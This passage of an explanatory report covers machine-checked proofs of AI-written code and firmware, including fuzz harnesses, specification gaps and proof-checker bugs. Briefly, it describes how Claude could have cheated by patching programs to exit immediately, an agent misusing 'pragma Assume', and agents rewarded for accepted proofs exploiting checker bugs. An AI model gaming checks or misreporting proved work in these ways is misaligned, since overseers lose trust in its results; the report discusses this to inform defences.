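int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    int run = 0;                        /* high readings in a row */
    for (size_t i = 0; i + 1 < size; i += 2) {
        fake_temp  = data[i] + 256 * data[i + 1];
        called_off = 0;
        monitor_step();
        run = fake_temp > TEMP_LIMIT ? run + 1 : 0;
        assert(run < 50 || called_off);
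    }
    return 0;
}
```

Every two bytes of input become one temperature reading. The `assert` line crashes the program if 50 readings in a row were high and the monitor did not call `heater_off()`.

Random testing would be unlikely to find the 8-bit counter that wraps at the 256th high reading. If half of all random readings are high, the chance that a given run of 256 readings is all high is 2⁻²⁵⁶. Most fuzzers improve their odds by keeping inputs that reach new lines of code, but on the 256th high reading the monitor runs only lines it has already run. A proof that the program never crashes has to cover every reading, including that one.

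Lim and colleagues describe how the project turned such a harness into a theorem. The team compiled each library and its harness into a single RISC-V program. For C and C++ code, the compiler added checks that turn memory errors and undefined behaviour into crashes, which would otherwise often go unnoticed. A tool then combined the program with formal models of the RISC-V processor and of Linux, and generated the theorem without human help. In essence, the theorem is:

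*For every input under 64 MB, every response the modelled Linux can give and every memory layout, the program exits normally, with no memory error and no failed assertion.*

Claude wrote the proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, a small proof checker, accepted or rejected it. The model covers single-threaded programs (which run one sequence of instructions at a time) with a fixed memory budget, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The 123 libraries had 239 harnesses in total, and the work took a few weeks. Anthropic also published specifications for targets Claude could not prove.

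OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, so their length matters mainly because longer proofs take more tokens to generate. Lim and colleagues list token use among the things that must come down before verification can become as routine as fuzzing.

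Claude also found hundreds of bugs. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely generate. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Many harnesses test for more than crashes. Some, for instance, compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original. Proving that such a harness never crashes also shows that decompression restores the original data. OpenNET reports that, in separate work, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

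When Claude found a bug, it patched the library, and the tool generated a new theorem for the patched program. Claude could therefore have cheated by making the program exit immediately, so that it couldn't crash. The team penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited all the changes. A manufacturer that let an agent repair code this way would have to trust such audits as well as the proof checker.

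### What a proof about one harness covers

A harness usually calls a library in only one way, so a proof based on it can miss bugs that other callers would trigger. Lim and colleagues give the example of a small library that opens a stream, reads from it in pieces and closes it. The read function should check each request against the number of bytes that remain, but it checks against the total length of the stream. The harness reads once and stops, so it never crashes and a proof succeeds. If another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

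They propose harnesses that turn the input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules permit. A proof would then cover every program that obeys the rules. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge because these proofs are harder. The prover has to reason about sequences of any length and about data that persists between calls.

Firmware modules may be easier in this respect. Scania's interface contracts already list the functions other code may call and the order of the calls, which is much of what such a harness needs. The heater monitor has a single entry function, `monitor_step`, so the harness above includes every permitted sequence of calls.

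The processor also limits what the theorem covers. Leip quotes Anthropic as saying that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. A proof about a RISC-V program is good evidence about the library's source code, but it isn't a guarantee about an x86 program compiled from the same source.

Leip's team at the security company Zellic, working with a firm called V12, has begun to close this gap. Between mid-September and the end of October 2026, the team built a formal model of x86 programs under Linux and proved a security property of one complete program. x86 was much harder to handle than RISC-V. The x86 program's start-up code compares two strings with a function of 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the equivalent function in the RISC-V programs has 14 instructions and four jumps. The theorem assumes the exact processor model of the team's test machine, and it allows the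 program to crash during start-up, before its own code begins.

### Signal's encryption

A messaging program could be proved never to crash even if it sent everything unencrypted. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced more demanding proofs. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the company's AlphaProof Code agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (Newzroom dot Africa, 2026) reports that the DeepMind team decided what "secure" meant by specifying the security properties, and that the company published the proof files.

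The theorem covers one compiled test program that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that it doesn't cover the rest of Signal's library. Kohli and Chaudhuri report that the proof is over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes reports about 6.5 million. The agents took four weeks, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、AIで暗号アプリ「Signal」の実装を数学的に証明 4週間で600万行超* (2026).

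Even the lower figure is five times the length of a typical no-crash proof in the Anthropic project. The Signal result is in one respect the more encouraging of the two for firmware, because a heater monitor also has to do something specific, not just avoid crashing. But as with AES, the work started from a precise published protocol, which a new controller rarely has.

### Proofs about a copy

Some large projects prove theorems about a translation of the program rather than its original source or machine code. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 translated functions from CPython, the C program that runs most Python code, into Lean. The agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and then proved theorems about it. A function counted only after a second agent had reviewed the work.

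By November 2026, 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, had passed, with 613,318 lines of Lean. The work also produced 418 bug reports. Most were about small faults, but about 55 described ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

This is an effective way to find bugs, but tests are the only link between the copy and the C code, so the guarantee can't be stronger than those tests. If an agent copied the heater's 8-bit counter as a Lean integer, which has no upper limit, the copy could be proved correct even though the real counter wraps. The agents on the CPython project gave their copies arithmetic that wraps as C's does. A firmware team would have to check the copy's arithmetic for every variable.

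### A kernel on a bare machine

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified the compiled kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching, against a model of a complete RISC-V computer. This is the project closest to firmware. The programs in the Anthropic project run on Linux, but the xv6 kernel has to start the processor, respond to interrupts and control the devices itself, as firmware does. Zeldovich also worked on the Anthropic project.

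The processor part of the model came from RISC-V International, the body that maintains the instruction set. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added shared memory, two serial ports, a disk controller, an interrupt controller and power failures. They proved that the kernel always keeps its own data consistent, that ordinary programs can't corrupt its memory, and that the file system survives a power cut at any moment.

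They also proved that if a user types `echo hello world`, the only text the system can print in reply is `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. That result depends on the kernel, several user programs and the hardware model.

Claude Code wrote most of the proof, but the two researchers planned the method in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The work took 102 days, including building the framework. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, which MIT had used in teaching for years, and one in the official RISC-V model, which is part of the trusted base.

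| Project | Code covered | Proof | Ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 per line of C | about 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million lines | 240 per line of code, 183 per instruction | 102 days |
| Anthropic and Theorem, one typical program | about 18,000 instructions | 600,000 lines | 33 per instruction | a few weeks for all 239 |

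The projects proved different things, so the ratios don't measure efficiency. The seL4 proof shows that the C code does what its specification requires. The xv6 proof covers eight processor cores running at once, while the Anthropic proofs cover one thread and mostly show the absence of crashes. The times aren't directly comparable either, since seL4's is human labour and the other two are calendar time.

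### How far this carries to firmware

Much firmware is small and simple enough to suit these methods. A RISC-V instruction takes two or four bytes, so a program of 18,000 instructions fills between 36 and 72 kilobytes, about as much as many small microcontrollers can store. Their processors are also simple, and a compiler can't easily replace a short function with hundreds of specialised instructions as x86 libraries do. But many microcontrollers use ARM processors, and verifying their code this way would require an ARM model as complete as the RISC-V one.

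The agent could also write the firmware so that it is easier to verify. People wrote the OSS-Fuzz libraries and xv6 without planning to verify them, and the provers had to work with the code as it was. At secunet, the agents wrote the SPARK code, so they could change a type or simplify a loop when a proof failed.

The environment is a worse match for embedded firmware. Anthropic's model of Linux loads the program, gives it memory, passes it the input and cleans up when it exits. On a bare microcontroller, the firmware handles loading, memory and input itself, using registers and interrupts that differ from chip to chip. The xv6 project shows that agents can produce proofs at this level, but it covered only a few kinds of device, and two experts designed the specifications. A manufacturer would need models of its chip's timers, sensor inputs and other peripherals, which chip makers usually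 describe only in prose.

Firmware also never exits. A theorem that a program exits normally can apply to a harness for the heater monitor, but only for inputs under 64 MB. At two bytes per reading and one reading every 10 ms, that covers less than four days of operation. Some faults take longer to appear. For example, if a device counts milliseconds in a 32-bit variable, the count returns to zero after 49.7 days, and a harness would need about 860 MB of readings to reach that point. Engineers can raise the limit and run the proof again, but an invariant like the one for `count` is better because it covers any length of time.

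Each proof also applies to only one program file. If an agent changes a line of the monitor, or the manufacturer updates its compiler, the instructions may move and the old proof may no longer apply. Agents can repair proofs, and a modular proof reduces how much needs repair, but Lim and colleagues still list reusing proofs across programs as an unsolved problem. The proof also has to cover the exact file the manufacturer ships. For a small device, that file will often lack the checks a compiler adds for fuzzing, because they use memory and time.

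Neither Anthropic's project nor DeepMind's involved software that controls a physical process. An XML library works correctly if it eventually returns the right answer, but the heater monitor must respond within half a second. Even the xv6 theorem restricts only what the system may print and does not require it to print anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it responds. A heater monitor that stopped responding and left the heater on would still satisfy a theorem of the same form.

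## Why can code be proved correct and still be wrong?

A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets a formal specification. The program can still be wrong if the specification requires almost nothing or the wrong thing, if the proof leaves out part of the program, or if something in the trusted base is faulty.

Set notation helps to show where specifications go wrong. Let Code be the set of everything the program can do, Spec the set of behaviours the specification allows, and Need the set of behaviours that people can accept from the device. A proof establishes that

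Code ⊆ Spec.

The users want Code ⊆ Need. The proof guarantees this only if

Spec ⊆ Need.

The specification gap is the difference between Spec, the behaviours the specification allows, and Need, the behaviours that are acceptable in practice. Behaviours in Spec but outside Need are dangerous because the prover accepts programs that exhibit them. A specification that forbids acceptable behaviour does less harm, since it only makes the prover reject some good programs. No tool can prove that Spec lies inside Need, because nobody has written Need down in formal logic.

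### Proofs that state almost nothing

In the extreme case, Spec contains every behaviour and any program passes. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in AI-written code. In a repeat of an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten Dafny programs for each of the 164 small tasks in the HumanEval benchmark, and Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of them. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had proved that they would finish and would avoid errors such as reading past the end of an array, but nothing general about their results.

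The prompt probably caused this, because its worked example had no postcondition either. The example put the expected results in statements that Dafny assumes are true during the proof and checks only when the program runs. Most of the code probably worked, since 92.6% of the programs passed the benchmark's basic tests, but the proofs gave little evidence of that.

Vempaty and colleagues argue that a single "verified" percentage mixes up three questions, which they call surfaces:

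- Surface A: did the verifier accept the program?
- Surface B: does the proof refer to the specification at all?
- Surface C: does the specification capture what people asked for?

For surface B, they wrote a check that takes less than 10 ms. It assumes that the specification S is in a separate file, which defines named predicates (statements that are true or false of given values) and functions. Let E₁ to Eₙ be a program's postconditions, Ids(Eᵢ) the names that appear in Eᵢ, and Preds(S) the names that S defines. The check accepts the program if

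n ≥ 1 and there are an i and a p ∈ Preds(S) such that p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ).

The program needs at least one postcondition that mentions something from the specification. Only 1.9% of the accepted HumanEval programs had one, and the rates on two other benchmarks were 2.7% and 2.3%.

Vempaty and colleagues point out that a contract can fail the check without being empty. The postcondition `r == 2 * x` determines the result completely, but it fails because it uses no name from the specification file. The check also accepts a predicate that is always true. The 94.7% with no postcondition is therefore better evidence of empty proofs than the 1.9%.

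The team's own system, VCG, runs the check while its agents work, so every verified component it delivers has passed it. Its programs, translated from Dafny into Rust, still failed hidden tests in 11.48% of 1,080 fully verified cases on one benchmark and 14.82% of 1,545 on another. Weak specifications, faults in the translation or faults in the tests could explain these failures, and the experiment doesn't show which did.

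The Post2Exe method tests the specification more directly. It turns a postcondition into a small program and checks that this program accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. On the second benchmark, 1,316 of VCG's programs were verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed Post2Exe and the benchmark's other checks. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

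A contract can also be empty because it assumes something impossible. Suppose an agent wants to state that the heater's sensor reads between −40 and 125 °C, but gets both comparison signs the wrong way round:

```c
/*@ assigns \nothing;
    ensures \result < -40 && \result > 125; */
int read_temp(void);
```

No number meets both conditions in the contract for `read_temp`. If the proof doesn't cover the function's code, Frama-C assumes the contract holds. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover can then "prove" that a monitor shuts off the heater in time, even if the monitor only reads the sensor.

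Language models do produce such contradictions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to translate the false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into Lean. The correct value of 3ˣ⁺² is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false statement became provable.

Experts make similar mistakes. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined C code that others had already verified and found serious bugs in its specifications, some of them years old. In one case, a simplified stand-in for a function hid an error. Reports of which lines the verification had reached did not reliably reveal the bugs, so the study added a search for postconditions that no execution can reach. Frama-C's WP plugin has a related option, smoke tests, which tries to prove `false` at various points in the code. If it succeeds,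 either the assumptions contradict each other or the program can never reach that point.

### Contracts that demand the wrong thing

The heater must lose power within 500 ms. Suppose whoever writes the contract forgets that the monitor counts calls from the scheduler, or ticks, which come every 10 ms, and writes this:

*If the last 500 readings all exceeded the limit, the monitor calls `heater_off()`.*

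An agent sets N to 500, and the prover accepts the program. The proof is valid, but 500 ticks take 500 × 10 ms = 5 seconds, ten times as long as the requirement allows. Tests derived from the contract would pass too. One defence is to keep the requirement in its original unit and let the compiler do the conversion:

```c
#define TICK_MS 10
_Static_assert(N * TICK_MS <= 500, "shutdown too late");
```

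With N = 500 the product is 5,000, so the code does not compile. The rule catches only mistakes that somebody foresaw, and both of its numbers have to be right.

An agent that reads the code before writing the contract may copy the code's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 903 faulty C programs submitted to programming contests. Three models each received every program with its requirement in English and wrote an ACSL contract, without being told that the code was wrong. A faithful contract should have made Frama-C's proof fail, but the proof succeeded in 185 of 2,709 cases. The paper classifies 111 of these contracts as misled, meaning that they followed the faulty code instead of the requirement, and the other 74 as too weak. GPT-5.5 had the fewest successful proofs, 33, but 27 of them relied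 on misled contracts.

Proofs succeeded in 185 of 2,709 attempts on wrong programs (6.8%) and in only 277 of 1,500 attempts on correct ones (18.5%), with the models writing the contracts. Of the 462 programs Frama-C accepted, 40% were therefore wrong. That share is partly due to the benchmark containing more wrong programs than right ones. With equal numbers of each and the same success rates, it would be about 27%. Frama-C's soundness doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that a program meets its contract. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so a better setup might make fewer mistakes.

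Ariane 5's reused guidance software did what its specification required, yet the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence in June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to a routine that served no purpose after lift-off but was still running because Ariane 4 had once needed it. The routine tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, but the number was too large and the conversion caused an error. The specification required the processor to record any such error and shut down, so it did. The backup unit, running the same software, had shut down for the same reason 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

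The board found that the supplier was "only following the specification given to it". The specification rested on the assumption that errors would come from random hardware faults, which a backup can cover. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's requirements.

A formal proof might not have helped. To prove that the conversion could not fail, an engineer would have needed an upper bound on the number. The developers believed that such a bound existed, and the proof would have succeeded with that belief as a precondition. But writing down the precondition would have made the assumption explicit, whereas the board found that the project's documentation had obscured it from outside reviewers.

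Experts still disagreed about the cause of the failure. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* blames "specification and design errors in the software". *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* rejects that and blames a failure to capture the requirements of the whole rocket and its environment. On that view, the error came before anyone specified the software, so no check against the software's specification could have found it.

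### What the proofs of lean-zip left out

lean-zip is a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems states that, for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. In April 2026, a researcher tried to break it, as kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not give up on code it knew to be verified, and let Claude attack the program. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, or more than 105 million runs in all.

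The fuzzers found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but they did find a crash in the part that reads ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved no theorems. The header of a ZIP file records how much compressed data follows, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program.

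The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around, just as the heater's 8-bit counter does:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps to 23.

The Lean runtime reserves 23 bytes, and the program may then write far more data than that into the reserved space. Every version of Lean had this bug, and every proof about a Lean program assumed the runtime was correct.

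The experiment is mostly encouraging evidence for formal verification, since 105 million attempts to break the proved part failed. However, the theorem about compressing and decompressing is weaker than it looks. It would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, and it doesn't cover damaged or hostile files that the compressor never produces. lean-zip has further theorems about parts of the compression format, which rule out some trivial implementations of this kind.

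Firmware written in C has a smaller equivalent of Lean's runtime. It includes the code that prepares memory before the main program starts and the routines that compilers add for operations the chip lacks, such as division on some small processors. A proof about the C source of `monitor_step` covers none of this code, but proofs about the complete compiled program, like those from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do cover it.

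### Faults in the proof checker

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Ramana Kumar had discovered that a malicious program running inside Lean could make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and therefore of any statement. The kernel failed to check certain parts of a definition. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that Lean normally catches errors in those parts before the definition reaches the kernel, so an attacker has to send the definition to the kernel directly.

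A second proof checker did not necessarily help. The original demonstration, a false proof about the Collatz conjecture in number theory, also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda lacked the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, and the false proof exploited both.

Two months later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof, only a few lines long, that Lean displayed as checked. This fault was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text. The company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

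All these false proofs were deliberate. An honest mistake in an agent's proof would be very unlikely to take the form needed to exploit such a bug. But an agent that is rewarded for every accepted proof has a reason to look for these bugs. In December 2025, the researcher Rute (2025) wrote on a Lean discussion forum that AI had so far rarely exploited Lean's quirks but might do so more often.

### How much does a proof checker settle?

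Kleppmann supports AI-written proofs because a proof checker rejects a bad proof regardless of what produced it. Kleppmann called it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker", which looks too strong after the Lean bugs, though developers can repair a checker once for everybody. Kleppmann expected people to stop reading AI-written code, as they have stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce. The remaining challenge would be defining the specification correctly. Kleppmann considered that much easier than writing a proof by hand, and thought AI could help translate between ordinary and formal language with manageable risk.

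Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is less confident about what remains. A failed test gives a single case that anyone can rerun, but a proof makes a claim about every case, so one mistake in a definition, a hardware model or the prover can invalidate the whole claim. People trusted seL4 and CompCert partly because experts had reviewed them for years and built on them, yet both had bugs. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than those experts can review. Keles proposes naming the properties proved and everything the proof assumes, instead of calling software verified.

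In an earlier post, Keles argued that the translation from ordinary language into logic is part of the trusted base, because no tool can check it. The worry dates back to at least 1979, when *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, predicted that proofs of programs would never play the role that proofs play in mathematics, partly because the specifications of real programs are so complex.

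Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells the verification expertise it recommends. They agree that AI-written proofs are a good way to find bugs, but add that a proof can be about the wrong model of a program as well as the wrong specification. For one benchmark, researchers outside the company asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original paper on etcd's underlying algorithm. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, the formal models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

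Both sides accept that a sound checker will reject a faulty proof, but they disagree about how often the specification will be wrong and whether anyone will notice. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 contracts that AI had written for Rust functions, together with proofs in Verus. Only 42.3% of the contracts that Verus accepted passed three further checks without a warning. For example, one function was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. Its contract specified the length of the result but did not require the result to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would have allowed [9].

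That standard is strict, because one check required Verus to prove that the new contract was equivalent to a reference contract, and a failed proof doesn't show that they differ. Most of the contracts that failed this check did so at least partly because Verus could not show that they allowed everything the reference allows. A contract whose only fault is being too strict is inconvenient rather than dangerous. Examples of right and wrong behaviour give firmer evidence, and they revealed faults in 23.6% of the accepted contracts.

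These results support Keles where a model writes its own specification. Kleppmann's view holds up better where people write a short specification or take it from a published standard. The heater's main requirement, for example, fits in one sentence. The steering-fluid module at Scania is a harder case because its contracts were much longer than its code and it isn't obvious that they are easier to read.

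### Keeping the contract away from the code

The simplest protection is to have a person or another agent write the contract from the requirement without seeing the code, so that they can't copy its mistakes, and then lock the contract.

Writing a contract without seeing the code makes the proof harder. When the models in the experiment by Wang, Chen and colleagues saw only the requirement and the function's name and inputs, 9.3% of their contracts for correct programs passed, compared with 18.5% when they also saw the code. A complete ACSL contract for a program with loops includes loop invariants, which nobody can write without knowing the loops. The manufacturer can instead derive the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement and let the coding agent add only the invariants and ghost code, which can't weaken what the proof has to establish.

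A contract that is faithful to the requirement can also be harder to prove. One task was to count the cells in a diamond that grows by a layer at each step. The code used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the contract, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the count layer by layer, as the task did, and Frama-C could not prove that the formula matches this definition.

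Telling one model to think about the requirement first is not enough. The researchers tried a two-step prompt in which the model worked out the expected behaviour from the requirement before seeing the code. For the faulty programs, the number of faithful contracts rose from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. It reached 799 after they added rounds of repair, with a language model judging when to stop. Using separate agents does not remove the problem either. VCG has one agent for specifications and another for code, but both use Claude Opus 4.7, so they could misread a vague requirement in the same way.

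### Testing the contract

Engineers can test a contract before any code exists by listing behaviours and checking which ones it allows. For the heater contract with the mistaken 500 ticks, the results would look like this:

| Time above the limit before the monitor cuts the heater | Requirement (500 ms) | Contract (500 ticks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | acceptable | allows it |
| 0.6 seconds | unacceptable | allows it |
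| 5.5 seconds | unacceptable | forbids it |

The middle row reveals the mistake, which a list with only the top and bottom rows would have missed. To catch such mistakes, the tester has to take the times from the requirement, in milliseconds, and include behaviour that is only slightly wrong. Even a good list is only a sample of possible behaviour. In *VerusEval*, just 63.2% of the contracts that passed all their examples were provably equivalent to the reference.

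The prover itself can help. *VerusEval* asks Verus to prove that a precondition is always false or that a postcondition is always true, and either proof shows that the contract is worthless. Verus can also compare a contract with a reference. Let P and Q be the new precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ those of the reference. The new contract is at least as strong if

P₀ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q₀,

meaning that it accepts every input the reference accepts and promises at least as much about the result. A firmware team could have two people write the heater's contract separately and let the prover compare them. If one wrote 50 ticks and the other 500, the comparison would fail in one direction, and the two would have to find out why.

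### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing can reveal gaps in a contract. A tool makes a small change to a program that has been proved to meet its contract, such as deleting a line or changing a number, and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the contract may not cover whatever the change affected.

The ACSL contract shown earlier for `monitor_step` requires only that `count` stays between 0 and N. If a tool deletes the line that calls `heater_off()`, the proof still succeeds, which shows that the contract does not require a shutdown. Somebody has to review each change that the proof still accepts, because some don't affect the monitor's behaviour and so don't reveal a gap in the contract. For example, replacing `count >= N` with `count == N` has no effect, since `count` never exceeds N.

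Mutation can't detect the confusion of ticks and milliseconds, because it measures how tightly a contract constrains the program, not whether the contract requires the right behaviour. With N and the contract both set to 500, changing N to 600 makes the proof fail, so the contract looks strict even though it requires the wrong value.

### Unproved assumptions and second checkers

Provers usually have commands that accept a claim without proof, like the `pragma Assume` that an agent misused at secunet. Dafny has one that marks a statement as an axiom and another that switches off verification for part of a program. A script can reject such commands, as one did in the vericoding experiment. Rute estimates that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

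A proof about firmware has to assume how some functions behave, because they read or control hardware that the proof doesn't include. The contradictory contract for `read_temp` contains no forbidden command, so banning those commands wouldn't catch it. A list of all contracts that the prover trusts without proof would at least show a reviewer where to look, and the smoke tests would expose this particular contradiction.

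Lean encourages people to write independent checkers, and Lean (2026) lists three besides the official kernel. If two checkers disagree, at least one has a bug. According to Lean's release notes, some kernel bugs can also get past comparator, Lean's tool for validating submitted proofs, unless the user adds an external checker. Two checkers are unlikely to make the same accidental mistake, but the false Collatz proof shows that someone who searches for bugs can find one in each and combine them. Keeping both checkers up to date helps, because the old version of nanoda contained a bug that its developers had just fixed.

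Frama-C can pass each obligation to several solvers, but it normally counts the obligation as proved if one of them succeeds. A manufacturer could require both Z3 and Alt-Ergo to succeed. That would protect against a bug in one solver, but not against a bug in the part of Frama-C that writes the obligations.

### What people still have to review

A reviewer who doesn't read the code still has to read the contracts and the lists of trusted assumptions and of code that the proof leaves out. Language models can do a first pass. Wang, Chen and colleagues also had a model reason through the code in ordinary language and judge whether it met the requirement, and its verdicts were more reliable than proofs against model-written contracts. But models can't replace the reviewer, because they miss too many errors. In a study of Verus contracts that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models acting as judges missed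 a quarter of the faulty ones.

People miss faults too. *VerusEval*'s automatic screening flagged 61 of the 762 reference contracts as suspicious, and reviewers judged 36 of these probably defective, although the benchmark had treated all of them as correct. When the researchers corrected one reference contract, 10 of the 11 AI-written contracts that had failed the comparison with it turned out to be equivalent to the corrected version. On Ariane 5, partners at several levels of the project had agreed which conversions to leave unprotected.

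Testing the real system can reveal mistakes that every document shares. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes the verification of a payment system already in use. An experiment in the payment provider's test environment revealed a difference between the code and reality that the researchers' emulator could not have shown. The Ariane board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. For the heater, an engineer could warm the sensor past its limit and time the relay. One such test would reveal little about rare faults, but it would immediately show that the heater stays on for five seconds instead of half a second.

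## Can timing, interrupts and hardware behaviour be bounded?

The contract for `monitor_step` specifies what each call does, but not how long it takes. A proof that the monitor calls `heater_off()` after 50 high readings in a row would still hold if every call took a minute. Most proofs about C code have this limit, because the C standard doesn't define how long any statement takes. Bedarkar, Elbeheiry and colleagues (2025) proved a C scheduler correct in *RefinedProsa*. They noted that the correctness proof didn't cover timing, and added timing in a separate step.

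Engineers analyse a task's execution time and response time separately. The worst-case execution time is an upper bound on how long the task's code can take on given hardware if nothing interrupts it. The response time, which must meet the deadline, also includes time spent waiting while other code uses the processor.

### Worst-case execution time

The usual way to estimate maximum execution time is to run the code on many inputs and record the longest time. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) explains that this generally underestimates the maximum, because nobody knows which input is the slowest.

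Suppose the heater's `read_temp` checks up to 1,000 times whether a measurement is ready, and each check takes 40 processor cycles. On a 16 MHz chip, a working circuit that needs 50 checks takes 0.125 ms. A broken circuit uses all 1,000 checks, which takes 2.5 ms, and tests on working boards never show this longer time.

A worst-case execution time reported for AI-written firmware may be only the longest time observed, not an upper bound. Abtahi and Azim (2025), in *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, ran such firmware on an emulator and reported a worst-case execution time of 8.6 ms. They list it next to jitter, the variation in timing, so it is probably an observed maximum.

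A static analysis tool computes a bound on execution time without running the code. It starts from the final machine code, because the compiler may have rearranged the source, and reconstructs the possible paths through the program. It then works out the range of values each variable can have, which often shows how many times a loop can run and which paths are impossible. It uses a model of the processor to bound the time each block of instructions can take.

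Finding the slowest path then becomes an optimization problem. If block i takes at most tᵢ cycles and runs xᵢ times, the tool looks for the largest possible value of

x₁t₁ + x₂t₂ + … + xₙtₙ,

subject to constraints on how often each block can run. In the heater monitor, suppose `heater_off()` takes at most 3,000 cycles and everything except the checks takes 5,000. Each call of the monitor makes at most 1,000 checks and calls `heater_off()` at most once, so the bound is

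1,000 × 40 + 3,000 + 5,000 = 48,000 cycles, or 3 ms at 16 MHz.

The tool has to find the exact maximum, because an approximate answer could be lower than the time of a real run.

If the tool can't work out the maximum number of times a loop can run, a person has to supply it. Wilhelm and colleagues found that most of the problems in industrial case studies came from these loop limits and similar annotations. Each annotation is part of the trusted base. If an agent wrote a limit of 100 instead of 1,000, the computed bound would fall to 0.75 ms without the code running any faster.

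### Caches and several cores

On simple 8-bit and 16-bit processors, each instruction takes a roughly fixed time, and the tool only has to find the slowest path. In case studies on processors without caches, the computed bounds were mostly 5% to 15% above the measured times.

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used instructions and data. It makes an instruction's execution time depend on what ran before, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. The timing analysis tool works out which instructions are certain to be in the cache at each point and must allow for a slow fetch of every other instruction. This can make the bound much too high. For example, if a loop runs 100 times and only the first pass needs slow fetches, the other passes might take half as long. Allowing for slow fetches on every pass would then nearly double the bound.

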